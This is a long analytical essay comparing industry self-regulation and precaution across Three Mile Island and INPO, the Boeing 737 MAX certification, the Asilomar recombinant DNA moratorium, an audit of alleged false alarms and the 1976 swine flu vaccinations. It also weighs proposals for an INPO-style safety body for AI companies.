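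Regulators can also approve a product for only some uses and users. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, and later for a cancer of the bone marrow. Doctors and pharmacists must register before supplying it, and women who could become pregnant must take regular pregnancy tests.

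## Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX: when industry checks itself

A steamboat inspector could test a boiler with a hand pump without relying on the owner's word, but nobody can check a nuclear power station or an airliner that way. Most of the people who understand these machines work for the companies that build and run them, so governments often let those companies do part of the checking. People usually cite the American nuclear industry after 1979 as a success of this approach and the Boeing 737 MAX as a failure.

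### A stuck valve at Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel goes on producing heat after a shutdown, so water has to keep flowing over it. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

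Emergency pumps came on and began to replace the lost water at 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators cut this to less than 100. They had been trained never to let the pressuriser, a tank connected to the top of the cooling system, fill completely. Its water level was rising, so they thought the system had too much water. But the water around the fuel was turning to steam, and no instrument showed this directly. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and some of the important indicators were on the back of the control panel. Much of the fuel was uncovered for long periods, and the metal casing failed on about 90% of the fuel rods.

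President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Its report that October, *The Need For Change*, found that the plant had contained nearly all the dangerous material. Between 13 and 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, while 7.5 million stayed in the cooling system. As an example of the health effects, the commission gave an estimate of 0.7 extra cancer deaths on average among the two million people living within 50 miles, which corresponds to about a 50% chance of no deaths, a 35% chance of one and a 12% chance of two. About 325,000 of the same people would die of cancer anyway, so nobody could ever detect the difference. The worst effect on health was severe but short-lived mental stress.

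The financial damage was much larger. The commission expected the accident to cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the owner could repair the reactor, and more if it could not. The reactor never ran again. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency responsible for reactor safety, proposed to fine the operator $155,000, which was the most the law allowed, according to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*. Fines that small added little to the financial reasons for avoiding another accident.

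### The warning from Davis-Besse

Almost the same thing had happened eighteen months earlier. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The water level in the pressuriser rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps. They were lucky, because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

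Both the manufacturer and the NRC investigated. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memo that if the reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the fuel would have been uncovered. He urged the company to send operators clear instructions. An NRC official pointed out the same danger in January 1978, and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, sent his own analysis to the manufacturer and the agency. The Kemeny Commission found that nobody passed any of this on to the companies running the reactors.

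This failure differed from the one at Britain's agriculture ministry, where officials restricted news of BSE because they feared the publicity. The American warnings went to people who had good reason to want them, but got lost because no one was responsible for following a safety question through to an answer. The commission called this a lack of "closure". A letter to operators would have cost almost nothing and might well have prevented the accident, since the emergency pumps would have protected the fuel if the operators had left them running.

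Other investigators had blamed the operators. The commissioners agreed that the operators had turned a minor fault into a serious accident, but they thought poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room had made this likely. Regulators and engineers had concentrated on the largest imaginable accident, a break in a huge pipe, which happens too fast for people to intervene. They paid much less attention to small leaks, although a 1974 government study had shown these were much more likely and could be just as damaging. On that study's figures, American reactors had already run long enough for an accident like this one to be expected.

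The commission was especially hard on the NRC. Congress had created the agency in 1974 by splitting the old Atomic Energy Commission, so that the same people would no longer both regulate and promote nuclear power. Britain later made a similar change when it took food safety away from its agriculture ministry. But the Kemeny Commission's findings quoted one of the NRC's own commissioners, who told the inquiry that the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". Many of the staff had moved to the new agency and kept their old habits.

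The Kemeny Commission also did not think that more rules would solve the problem. The existing rules were so long and complicated that companies put their effort into complying and assumed that a compliant plant was safe. The commission recommended strict government standards, but also said that the industry must "set and police its own standards of excellence".

### How the nuclear industry inspects itself

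By then the industry had already started. The heads of the power companies had concluded that they could deal with regulators and poor performance better together than separately, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. In 1979 they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a reactor joined.

About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant that includes experienced staff from other power companies. They watch how people run the plant and go home with ideas for their own. In World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, Jim Ellis, then INPO's president, said that the visits had drawn on some 13,000 experts over the years and that INPO could not legally act as an advocate for nuclear power. INPO avoided the language of regulation from the beginning. In a transcript held by the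 Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an INPO representative explains that it would set "benchmarks of excellence" and not standards.

The best-known study of INPO is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the companies' shared fear that one more accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them. Rees describes how INPO grades each plant and reveals the grades to the chief executives at a private meeting. An executive whose plant has done badly has to sit among colleagues who know its grade and know that an accident at his plant could ruin them. INPO keeps the grades from the public, on the theory that plant staff will talk more openly to visitors who won't publish what they hear.

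Money adds to this pressure. The industry's mutual insurer bases premiums partly on the grades, and the blogger Jack Devanney notes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, also requires all reactor owners to contribute if the damage from an accident at one plant exceeds that plant's own insurance. So each company has a financial interest in how well the others run their reactors.

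INPO's criticism of Philadelphia Electric, which owned the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, was much more effective once the government had shown that it would close a plant. INPO had privately criticised the company for years, and the company had changed little. In March 1987 the NRC learned that control room operators were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then sent the board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives left. Devanney, who thinks very little of the NRC, presents INPO as proof that the industry could do without it, but Peach Bottom is good evidence against that.

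### Did it make reactors safer?

American reactors have run better since 1979. Their output rose from about 56% of the maximum possible in 1980 to about 88% in 2000, mostly because they broke down less and spent less time under repair. No American power reactor has had a meltdown since Three Mile Island.

It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. All the companies joined at once, so there is no group of non-members to compare them with. Regulation and the electricity market also changed over the same period. In a 1989 review of the decade, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported substantial changes to its own practices as well as the industry's. From the late 1990s, many states made power companies compete, and specialist firms bought up reactors, which gave owners a strong reason to keep them running. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in *Deregulation, Consolidation,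 and Efficiency* (2012) that these changes alone raised output by about 10%.

The absence of another meltdown is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Before the accident, American reactors had run for a little over 400 reactor-years (the operating years of all reactors added together). Since then they have run for more than 4,000. If safety had never improved, and one meltdown was bound to happen at a random moment in those 4,400 reactor-years, the chance of it falling in the first 400 would be 400 ÷ 4,400, or about 9%. That is low enough to suggest that safety improved but not to prove it, and it doesn't show what caused any improvement.

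INPO has missed at least one serious problem. In March 2002, again at Davis-Besse, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The leak had gone on for years, and neither INPO's visiting teams nor the NRC's inspectors had caught it. Outside the United States, an equivalent body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, formed after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The owner of Japan's Fukushima plant belonged to it, and three of the plant's reactors melted down in 2011.

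INPO's secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the grades are fair or whether a plant with a bad grade improved. People living near Peach Bottom had no way of knowing what the rest of the industry thought of the plant. INPO probably did help on balance, because it filled the gap that the Kemeny Commission had found after the first Davis-Besse incident. Operators now had an organisation whose job was to tell them what had gone wrong elsewhere. But INPO's warmest supporters tend to have worked with it, and nobody has isolated its effect.

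### Can good organisation prevent accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of inevitable accidents began with Three Mile Island. He sorted technologies by whether they had *complex interactions*, which operators cannot foresee, and *tight coupling*, which lets trouble spread too fast to stop. An assembly line has simple interactions, since a fault at one station visibly affects the next. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a problem in one department can last for months without harming the others. A dam is tightly coupled, but its interactions are fairly simple.

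A nuclear plant has both properties, and Perrow argued that they place contradictory demands on the people in charge. Because the interactions are complex, local staff must be free to investigate and improvise. But tight coupling leaves no time to improvise, so staff must also follow strict central procedures drilled in advance. No organisation can fully do both. Extra safety devices do not solve the problem, since each is another part that can interact with the rest, as the relief valve and its misleading light did. Perrow called the result a "normal accident" because it follows from the structure of the system, even if it is rare. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power but tolerate and improve technologies such as aviation, where he thought the benefits were larger and the worst accident smaller.

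Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, instead studied organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. They found that authority shifted with circumstances. On a carrier, officers give the orders in quiet periods, but even the most junior sailor on deck can stop a landing. This seemed to answer Perrow, since the same crew was centralised at one moment and decentralised the next. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) lists other habits that researchers have found in these "high-reliability organisations". Such organisations value maintenance as well as novelty, build in independent cross-checks, investigate failures without looking first for someone to blame, and treat small irregularities as information about the state of the system.

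The two schools agree on much of the practical advice but disagree about whether it is enough. High reliability researchers see redundancy and rehearsal as protection, while Perrow thought that backups made a system harder to understand and that organisations under commercial pressure would not learn honestly from their mistakes. The argument is hard to settle because each side can explain away most of the evidence. A follower of Perrow can say that a system with a long safe record has not had its accident yet, and a high reliability theorist can say that an organisation that had an accident was not really highly reliable.

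Three Mile Island fits Perrow's theory less well than he believed. The Kemeny Commission also called such an accident "eventually inevitable", but it blamed correctable deficiencies, such as training and the layout of the control room. The interaction that confused the operators was also foreseeable, since it had already happened at Davis-Besse and at least three people had separately explained the danger in writing. Perrow's theory is more useful as a warning about where to expect trouble than as a proof that prevention will fail. His doubts about honest learning, however, fit the Boeing case rather well.

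### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that each new type of American airliner is safe. It has never had enough engineers to check every part, so it delegates some of the checking. At Boeing, authorised representatives, who are employed and paid by the company, check for the FAA whether designs meet its rules.

The fullest account of how this worked for the 737 MAX is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. That is a reason to treat its judgements with care, but its main facts come from Boeing's own emails, minutes and test records, which are harder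 to dispute.

Boeing was in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus model, so it updated a design from the 1960s instead of starting again. The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which made the plane less stable in certain conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. If a sensor showed the nose pointing too steeply into the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down, without a command from the pilots. The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, the software could push a plane that was flying normally towards the ground.

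People inside Boeing knew about most of the weaknesses, and some of them were authorised representatives. The committee found no evidence that they told the FAA about any of the following:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew of the test.
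- In 2013 Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". A representative approved of the plan.
- In 2016 a representative questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, and what a faulty sensor would do to it. His colleagues did not properly deal with the concern.
- In 2017 and 2018 Boeing delivered planes on which a standard warning, meant to show that the two sensors disagreed, did not work. One representative knew.

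In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail further at low speeds. Within hours, the company asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who gave it did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had timed the two steps deliberately.

In a 2016 Boeing survey of the representatives, 39% of respondents said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it, so they were not simply careless. The FAA had similar trouble. In a 2020 draft survey of its safety staff, 49% of respondents thought safety concerns would go unaddressed, and 43% thought the agency delegated too much. FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing and overruled their own engineers, and staff who expect this have less reason to look for problems.

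Not everything on the list broke the rules. Boeing had no legal duty to share the 10-second test, and both Boeing and the FAA said afterwards that the certification had complied with regulations. The committee concluded that if a compliant design could lead to two crashes in five months, the whole system was "fundamentally flawed". This goes a little too far, because the FAA had delegated work for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation alone cannot explain the crashes. The FAA's more specific fault was to rely on people whose employer controlled their careers, without requiring them to report what they knew.

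### The flight before the crash

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a replacement sensor that gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the two pilots struggled against it. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told them which switches would cut power to the tail control. The pilots used them and landed safely. The captain reported the warning messages he had seen, but not the movement of the tail or the use of the switches.

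The next morning a new crew took off in the same plane. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in 13 minutes, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A complete log entry from the previous flight might have saved them, but that flight's captain could hardly have named MCAS, because Boeing had kept it out of the manual.

The first crash was a warning about every other MAX in service. The FAA issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to handle a tail control that moves by itself, but it did not mention MCAS. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, or roughly one every three years. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, expecting that the reminder to pilots would be enough for a few months.

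On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The plane crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did so on 13 March. The two airlines were very different, and three of the four pilots had thousands of hours on 737s, but some commentators blamed the airlines' maintenance and pilots. Investigators did find that Lion Air's record of the sensor repair was unreliable.

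Grounding a best-selling airliner after one crash would have been expensive, and in November 2018 the cause was not fully certain. Telling pilots everything about MCAS would have cost little by comparison. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and gave the agency more control over who may act on its behalf.

People describe both INPO and Boeing's arrangement as self-regulation, but they work differently:

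| | INPO's reviewers | Boeing's authorised representatives |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | INPO or another power company | Boeing |
| What they check | How a company runs its plant | Whether a design meets FAA rules |
| Who hears of a problem | The plant's chief executive and, through the grades, the heads of other companies | Boeing colleagues, and the FAA only if someone tells it |
| What a bad finding costs the reviewer's employer | Nothing, and it may prevent a shared disaster | Delay, redesign and extra pilot training |
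| Role of the government | The NRC also carries out its own inspections | The FAA relies on the representatives for part of its own work |

The last two rows matter most. A reviewer from another power company benefits if the plant he visits becomes safer, while a Boeing representative who found a fault created a problem for his own employer. The NRC also had a chance to find what INPO missed, but the FAA often had nobody else checking when Boeing's representatives kept quiet about MCAS.

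### An INPO for AI?

In September 2026 David Victor, a professor of public policy in San Diego, proposed in the Los Angeles Times that the big AI companies build their own version of INPO. He separates two jobs that people call regulation: learning about new risks and how to avoid them, and imposing binding rules and penalties. INPO does the first, and he thinks AI needs that first too. He would begin with a few large firms working in the United States and add others later. Victor sits on INPO's advisory board and offers no figures for his claim that INPO made the nuclear industry safer and more profitable.

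Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath, makes a similar case in Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. He suggests that companies test each other's models before release, share safety information securely and let independent auditors check that they keep to agreed limits. He is more worried than Victor that an industry body like this could become a cartel or a publicity exercise. He says it would work only if backed by public authority, and the history of Peach Bottom supports him.

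Both proposals assume that a disaster at one AI company would hurt the others, as happened in nuclear power. Bhardwaj notes that American support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979 after a failure at one site. But the public does not always punish a whole industry. When regulators grounded the MAX, Boeing's deliveries fell by more than half, to 380 planes in 2019, while Airbus delivered a record 863. If one AI company caused a disaster, its rivals might lose customers too, or they might gain the customers it lost. Nuclear companies could be more certain that an accident at another company would hurt them, because under the Price-Anderson Act they would have to pay part of the bill, whereas AI companies have no such arrangement.

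Competition is a bigger obstacle. In 1979 most American power companies were local monopolies, so their engineers could share everything they knew without losing customers. AI companies compete for the same users, investors and researchers, and their methods are their most valuable property. Victor accepts that they would not lend their best staff or expose their secrets, and proposes that the new body hire its own engineers at good salaries. That might work, but INPO was effective partly because reviewers took what they learned back to their own plants, and this would be lost. Competition law could also prevent rivals from agreeing to delay their products.

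The speed of change in AI is less of a problem than one might expect, because INPO mainly examines how people run a plant, not the design of the reactor. Reviewers could similarly ask whether an AI company secures its systems, follows up on strange results and listens to employees who raise concerns. Those habits last longer than any one model, so a visit every two years could still assess them, even though it would be useless for judging a model that its maker replaces within months. But reviewers would lack an agreed way to grade these habits. Nuclear companies could count emergency shutdowns and measure their workers' radiation doses, and nobody has equivalent figures for AI that rivals would accept as fair.

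Kroll and his colleagues would add that the measures AI companies do have can mislead. The "AUC" in their title stands for "area under the curve", a common score for how well a model sorts one thing from another. They argue that good scores describe a component, while safety depends on the whole system of people, incentives and machines around it. They draw six "unlearned lessons" from past disasters:

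- Organisations underestimate risks.
- Incentives push safety aside.
- Permanent rush uses up safety margins.
- Staff hide bad news.
- Safe components do not add up to a safe system.
- Designers pass responsibility to operators, who then take the blame.

The paper uses the MAX to illustrate the second lesson. Boeing argued that MCAS had worked well on a military tanker, although the airliner's version had important differences. An AI company makes a similar mistake if it assumes that a model that behaved well in one product will behave well in another. The paper's use of Three Mile Island is less convincing. It cites the accident as an example of scattered knowledge about maintenance, presumably because workers had left some backup water valves closed and operators took eight minutes to notice, but the Kemeny Commission thought the delay had little effect on the outcome. Davis-Besse would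 have been a much better example.

Many firms rush their work and dislike bad news without causing any deaths, so a regulator cannot use the six lessons to identify which company is in danger. Kroll and colleagues also refuse to discuss risks from AI systems that do not exist yet, which they consider a distraction. This is an odd restriction for a paper about foresight, since the Babcock & Wilcox engineer's memorandum was valuable because it described an accident that had not happened.

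Kroll and colleagues think self-regulation is only a show unless companies have strong outside incentives not to ignore known hazards and their experts can speak freely inside the company. AI companies may do fairly well on the second point, because skilled researchers are scarce and can leave a firm that they think is careless. Kroll and colleagues describe a working example from the software industry. Engineers who keep large websites running agree in advance with managers on an "error budget", the amount of failure that is acceptable in a given period. When a service has used up its budget, new features have to wait. Managers can overrule this, but they have to do it openly and explain themselves afterwards. Boeing's representatives had no comparable agreement to point to when they raised the problem of the single sensor.

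AI companies do badly on the first point. No American agency licenses frontier models, so none can withdraw a licence as the NRC could. No insurer can put an AI company out of business by refusing to cover it. Victor thinks the American government may no longer be able to make a credible threat to intervene, so he says the companies will have to build the consortium themselves. But the organisation he models it on developed under a regulator that could close reactors. Without such a regulator, the company most in need of criticism could ignore it, as Philadelphia Electric did for years, or decline to join. Victor also criticises the plan for "embedded evaluators", outside examiners working within AI companies, because they would lack independence. Reviewers paid by a consortium of the same companies would have part of the same problem.

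AI companies could copy one part of INPO before the rest by promptly telling each other when a model does something dangerous, even if no harm results, and what fixed it. They could do this without grades or agreement on what makes a model safe. They would have to promise not to use each other's reports in advertising, and the people who write the reports would probably need some legal protection, like the protection airline crews already have when they report their own mistakes.

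## Recombinant DNA and the record of false alarms

BSE, thalidomide and the 737 MAX show what can happen when people act on a warning too late. Anyone who studied only disasters would conclude that every warning deserves a response, because disasters don't show the drawbacks of acting early on a warning that turns out to be wrong. The drawbacks of precaution are easier to see in cases where the precaution came first.

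### Biologists stop their own experiments

In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes cancer in some animals, to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg planned to put the hybrid DNA into live *E. coli*. The biologist Bob Pollack heard about the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz and telephoned Berg to object. Berg was annoyed, but he talked to colleagues and dropped the experiment.

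The following year Herbert Boyer described a much easier method, which could join DNA from any two organisms. Biologists who heard him speak asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy put Berg in charge of a committee. In July 1974 the committee published a letter in *Science* and two other journals. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the committee asked scientists to voluntarily hold off on two types of experiment. One gave bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. The committee asked only for care with a third type, which put other animal DNA into plasmids.

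Katja Grace studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk and wanted to know whether such efforts ever succeed. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) found that everyone observed the moratorium, including scientists who thought it was a mistake. This can only be true of scientists who worked in the open. At about this time, the Soviet Union was starting a secret weapons programme that later used genetic engineering, and the letter in *Science* calling for the moratorium would not have stopped it.

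The moratorium lasted seven months, until a conference in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. The meeting was bad-tempered, and Boyer later called it "a nightmare". On the last night a law professor, Roger Dworkin, frightened the audience into wanting rules by explaining what might happen to scientists and their universities if an experiment hurt someone. The organisers had meant to issue recommendations in their own name because they did not expect agreement, but the participants insisted on a vote. They approved the recommendations overwhelmingly, though James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, voted against. The recommendations allowed most research to resume, with stricter containment for riskier work, and deferred a few experiments.

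### The containment levels of 1976

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American research in the field, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines combined physical barriers with weakened bacteria that would die if they escaped.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good laboratory practice |
| P2 | Restricted access and warning signs |
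| P3 | Safety cabinets, and air pressure that keeps air flowing into the room |
| P4 | A sealed laboratory with airlocks, and showers for staff on the way out |
| EK1 | The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which survives poorly in the gut |
| EK2 | A strain so weakened that no more than one cell in 100 million should survive outside |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose weakness tests in animals and people had confirmed |

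For example, a scientist who wanted to clone random pieces of monkey or human DNA generally needed either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. The guidelines banned some work, including cloning genes for potent toxins and releasing modified organisms into the environment.

Many people thought this was too lenient. On the day the NIH issued the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated televised meeting about banning all such research, which would have affected both Harvard and MIT, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). The council imposed a temporary ban and set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. The board eventually let the work go ahead with some extra safeguards.

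The moratorium and the guidelines delayed research, but probably by two or three years at most. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the gene for human insulin had to fly to Porton Down, a British defence laboratory, to use a P4 room. But people with diabetes already had insulin from pigs and cattle, so a delay of a year or two in making the human version harmed few of them.

Part of that delay was avoidable. Participants at Asilomar had expected frequent reviews and a gradual loosening of the rules. But the 1976 guidelines included no proper procedure for changing them, so a proposal to relax a rule could look like an attempt to break it. The first official revision took effect only in January 1979. After that the NIH revised the guidelines about every three months, and in the early 1980s it loosened them quickly. By 2015 they placed few constraints on ordinary work.

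Recombinant DNA turned out to be fairly safe, and Grace reports that scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known this in 1975. Scientists then did not know one important reassuring fact, that microbes in nature take up foreign DNA all the time. The guidelines also had an unintended benefit, because they forced chemists and others who were drawn to the new methods, but had no training in handling microbes, to learn to do so safely.

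It is much less clear that the precautions would have worked against a real danger. The weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers believed. Grace also illustrates the limits of containment. Suppose that organisms escape about once a month and that good procedures halve the rate. The procedures halve the harm if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but if a single escape would devastate civilisation, they only delay the disaster by about a month.

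### Why the pause held, and what it left out

The pause held even though the new method was, as Berg later said, easy enough for a high school class. It held because few people were doing the work, and most of them depended on the same funder and valued the good opinion of the same colleagues. Nobody enforced the moratorium, but the NIH could later refuse money to anyone who ignored the guidelines. Scientists also feared that Congress would write stricter rules if they did not write their own. The field had little commercial money yet, and a biologist who stopped one kind of experiment for seven months had plenty of other work to do. When companies entered the field, they followed the guidelines voluntarily, partly because they had money for safety and more to lose from an accident.

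Critics object mainly to how the organisers defined the problem. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch (2025), said the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends". David Baltimore, one of the organisers, ruled out discussion of genetic engineering in people and of biological weapons at the opening session. Sheldon Krimsky, who published a history of the controversy in 1982, complained that the participants had considered only the experiments they wanted to do themselves and had ignored commercial uses and misuse. He also thought that the organisers had kept one working group's dissenting report out of the main recommendations to avoid giving outsiders a reason to step in. Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), argued that scientists had turned a political question about who should control the technology into a technical one about containment, and that commercial competition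 was a major reason the controls were later relaxed.

Baltimore and Berg replied that the meeting succeeded because they kept it to scientific questions. They are probably right that a conference on the ethics of altering human beings would not have agreed on laboratory rules within a few days. But they had no plan for who would take up the questions they left out, which someone needed to do. They also invited few specialists in public health or ecology, though several of the feared harms fell in those fields. Pollack admitted that he might have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake, as it was for nearly everyone who voted at Asilomar.

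The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* notes that the biochemist Erwin Chargaff warned against letting the NIH regulate the research. The NIH was also the main funder of the work, so it had a double role rather like that of Britain's agriculture ministry. Whereas the ministry kept BSE quiet, the NIH began with strict rules, perhaps because it was under pressure from Congress and the public.

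Scientists, historians and others returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary. The agenda was much wider than in 1975. The Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* lists biological weapons, AI and the use of engineered organisms outside the laboratory among the subjects. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* explains that participants issued separate "entreaties" rather than a single set of recommendations, and that each entreaty needed the support of only 10% of those attending. One concern was mirror life, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. Campaigners had already issued a statement, reported in GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025), saying that scientists must not regulate themselves. The organisers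 had answered some of Krimsky's criticism by inviting more people and covering more topics, but the low threshold suggests that they did not expect broad agreement.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

One reassuring case proves little about precaution in general. The most systematic attempt to count such cases is the chapter by Hansen and Tickner in the second "Late lessons" volume, which accepted only four of 88 alleged false alarms. Hansen and Tickner found the 88 by searching publications and websites for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and by interviewing people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a handful of works critical of regulation. They then checked each one against reviews by international bodies, or by national agencies and journals where there was no international review. Adding up their list gives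 these totals:

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 32% (28 cases) |
| The science was unsettled | 36% (32 cases) |
| No government had regulated it | 13% (11 cases) |
| The critics had looked at only one of several risks | 8% (7 cases) |
| Regulating one risk would have increased another | 7% (6 cases) |
| A false alarm | 5% (4 cases) |

The four false alarms were the 1976 swine flu vaccinations, a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and extra planting of maize in 1971 against a blight that did much less damage than expected.

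Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers, but their method cannot show this. The 88 cases are the ones that critics of regulation chose to complain about, and the missed dangers are the ones that the editors of "Late lessons" chose to write about, so neither list is a fair sample of government decisions. Recombinant DNA, perhaps the best-known false alarm in modern biology, is not among the 88. Hansen and Tickner do usefully show that many of the critics' popular examples of over-regulation, such as acid rain and second-hand smoke, are poor ones.

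Some individual verdicts are also hard to accept. Hansen and Tickner put the link between BSE and vCJD among the unsettled cases in 2013, although the first volume of "Late lessons" had treated BSE as a true alarm. They call monosodium glutamate a real risk, while the US Food and Drug Administration regards it as generally safe. Their categories also leave out rules that are far too strict for a small but real danger. Britain's ban on beef on the bone would not have counted as a false alarm, because the bones did carry a tiny risk. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

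Two of Hansen and Tickner's own examples undercut their suggestion that governments can quickly catch a false alarm. American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968, after studies in which animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young, and approved no other irradiated food until the early 1980s. The saccharin label dated from 1977, when scientists knew that the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats but not that the mechanism was probably irrelevant to people. Congress did not remove the label until 2000. Both false alarms did limited damage, because people could still buy saccharin and food companies had other ways of killing bacteria. Hansen and Tickner rightly conclude that a false alarm does less damage when people have alternatives.

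### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

The swine flu programme is the most instructive of the four because the people in charge had sensible reasons for what they did. Two of them, David Sencer, who directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC), and Donald Millar, gave their account in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). According to them, tests showed that the virus had spread from person to person among more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, the army base in New Jersey where a soldier had died. Nobody under 50 had antibodies to it. The CDC's expert advisers met on 10 March and recommended vaccinating the population.

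They had to decide quickly, before vaccine manufacturers slaughtered their roosters. The manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished the next winter's supply. They usually slaughtered the roosters at that point, and without them production could not restart for several months.

That was a good reason to make the vaccine at once, but not to inject anyone. One adviser, Russell Alexander, suggested storing it until the virus reappeared. Sencer thought this would be too slow, because in 1957 a flu pandemic had arrived early and doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the worst outbreaks. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne, another adviser, still defended immediate vaccination decades later in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. On 24 March President Ford announced that the government would vaccinate everyone in the country.

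Preparing for a pandemic made economic sense. Congress provided $135 million for the vaccine programme, and the fairly mild pandemic of 1968 had killed 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion. If the vaccine prevented half of that economic loss, the programme would be expected to pay for itself if the chance of a pandemic was above 135 ÷ (0.5 × 3,900), or about 7%. Many experts thought the chance was higher, because they believed that a new strain had never appeared without causing an epidemic.

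But the case for injections got weaker over the summer. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four fell ill, all mildly. Nobody found the virus spreading outside Fort Dix. The manufacturers refused to release the vaccine unless the government accepted liability for any harm, which made the public suspect that something was wrong with it. Vaccination began in October, after about seven months without an outbreak beyond the base. Sencer said officials did reconsider the programme three times, but the third time they were already suspending it.

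In *Thinking in Time*, Neustadt and May recommend that decision-makers ask what new facts would change their minds, and by when. They call this "Alexander's question", after the adviser who wanted to store the vaccine. An answer in March might have been that the injections would start only if somebody found a case outside the base by September. Sencer and Millar admit that the programme was harder to change once the president had adopted it as his own.

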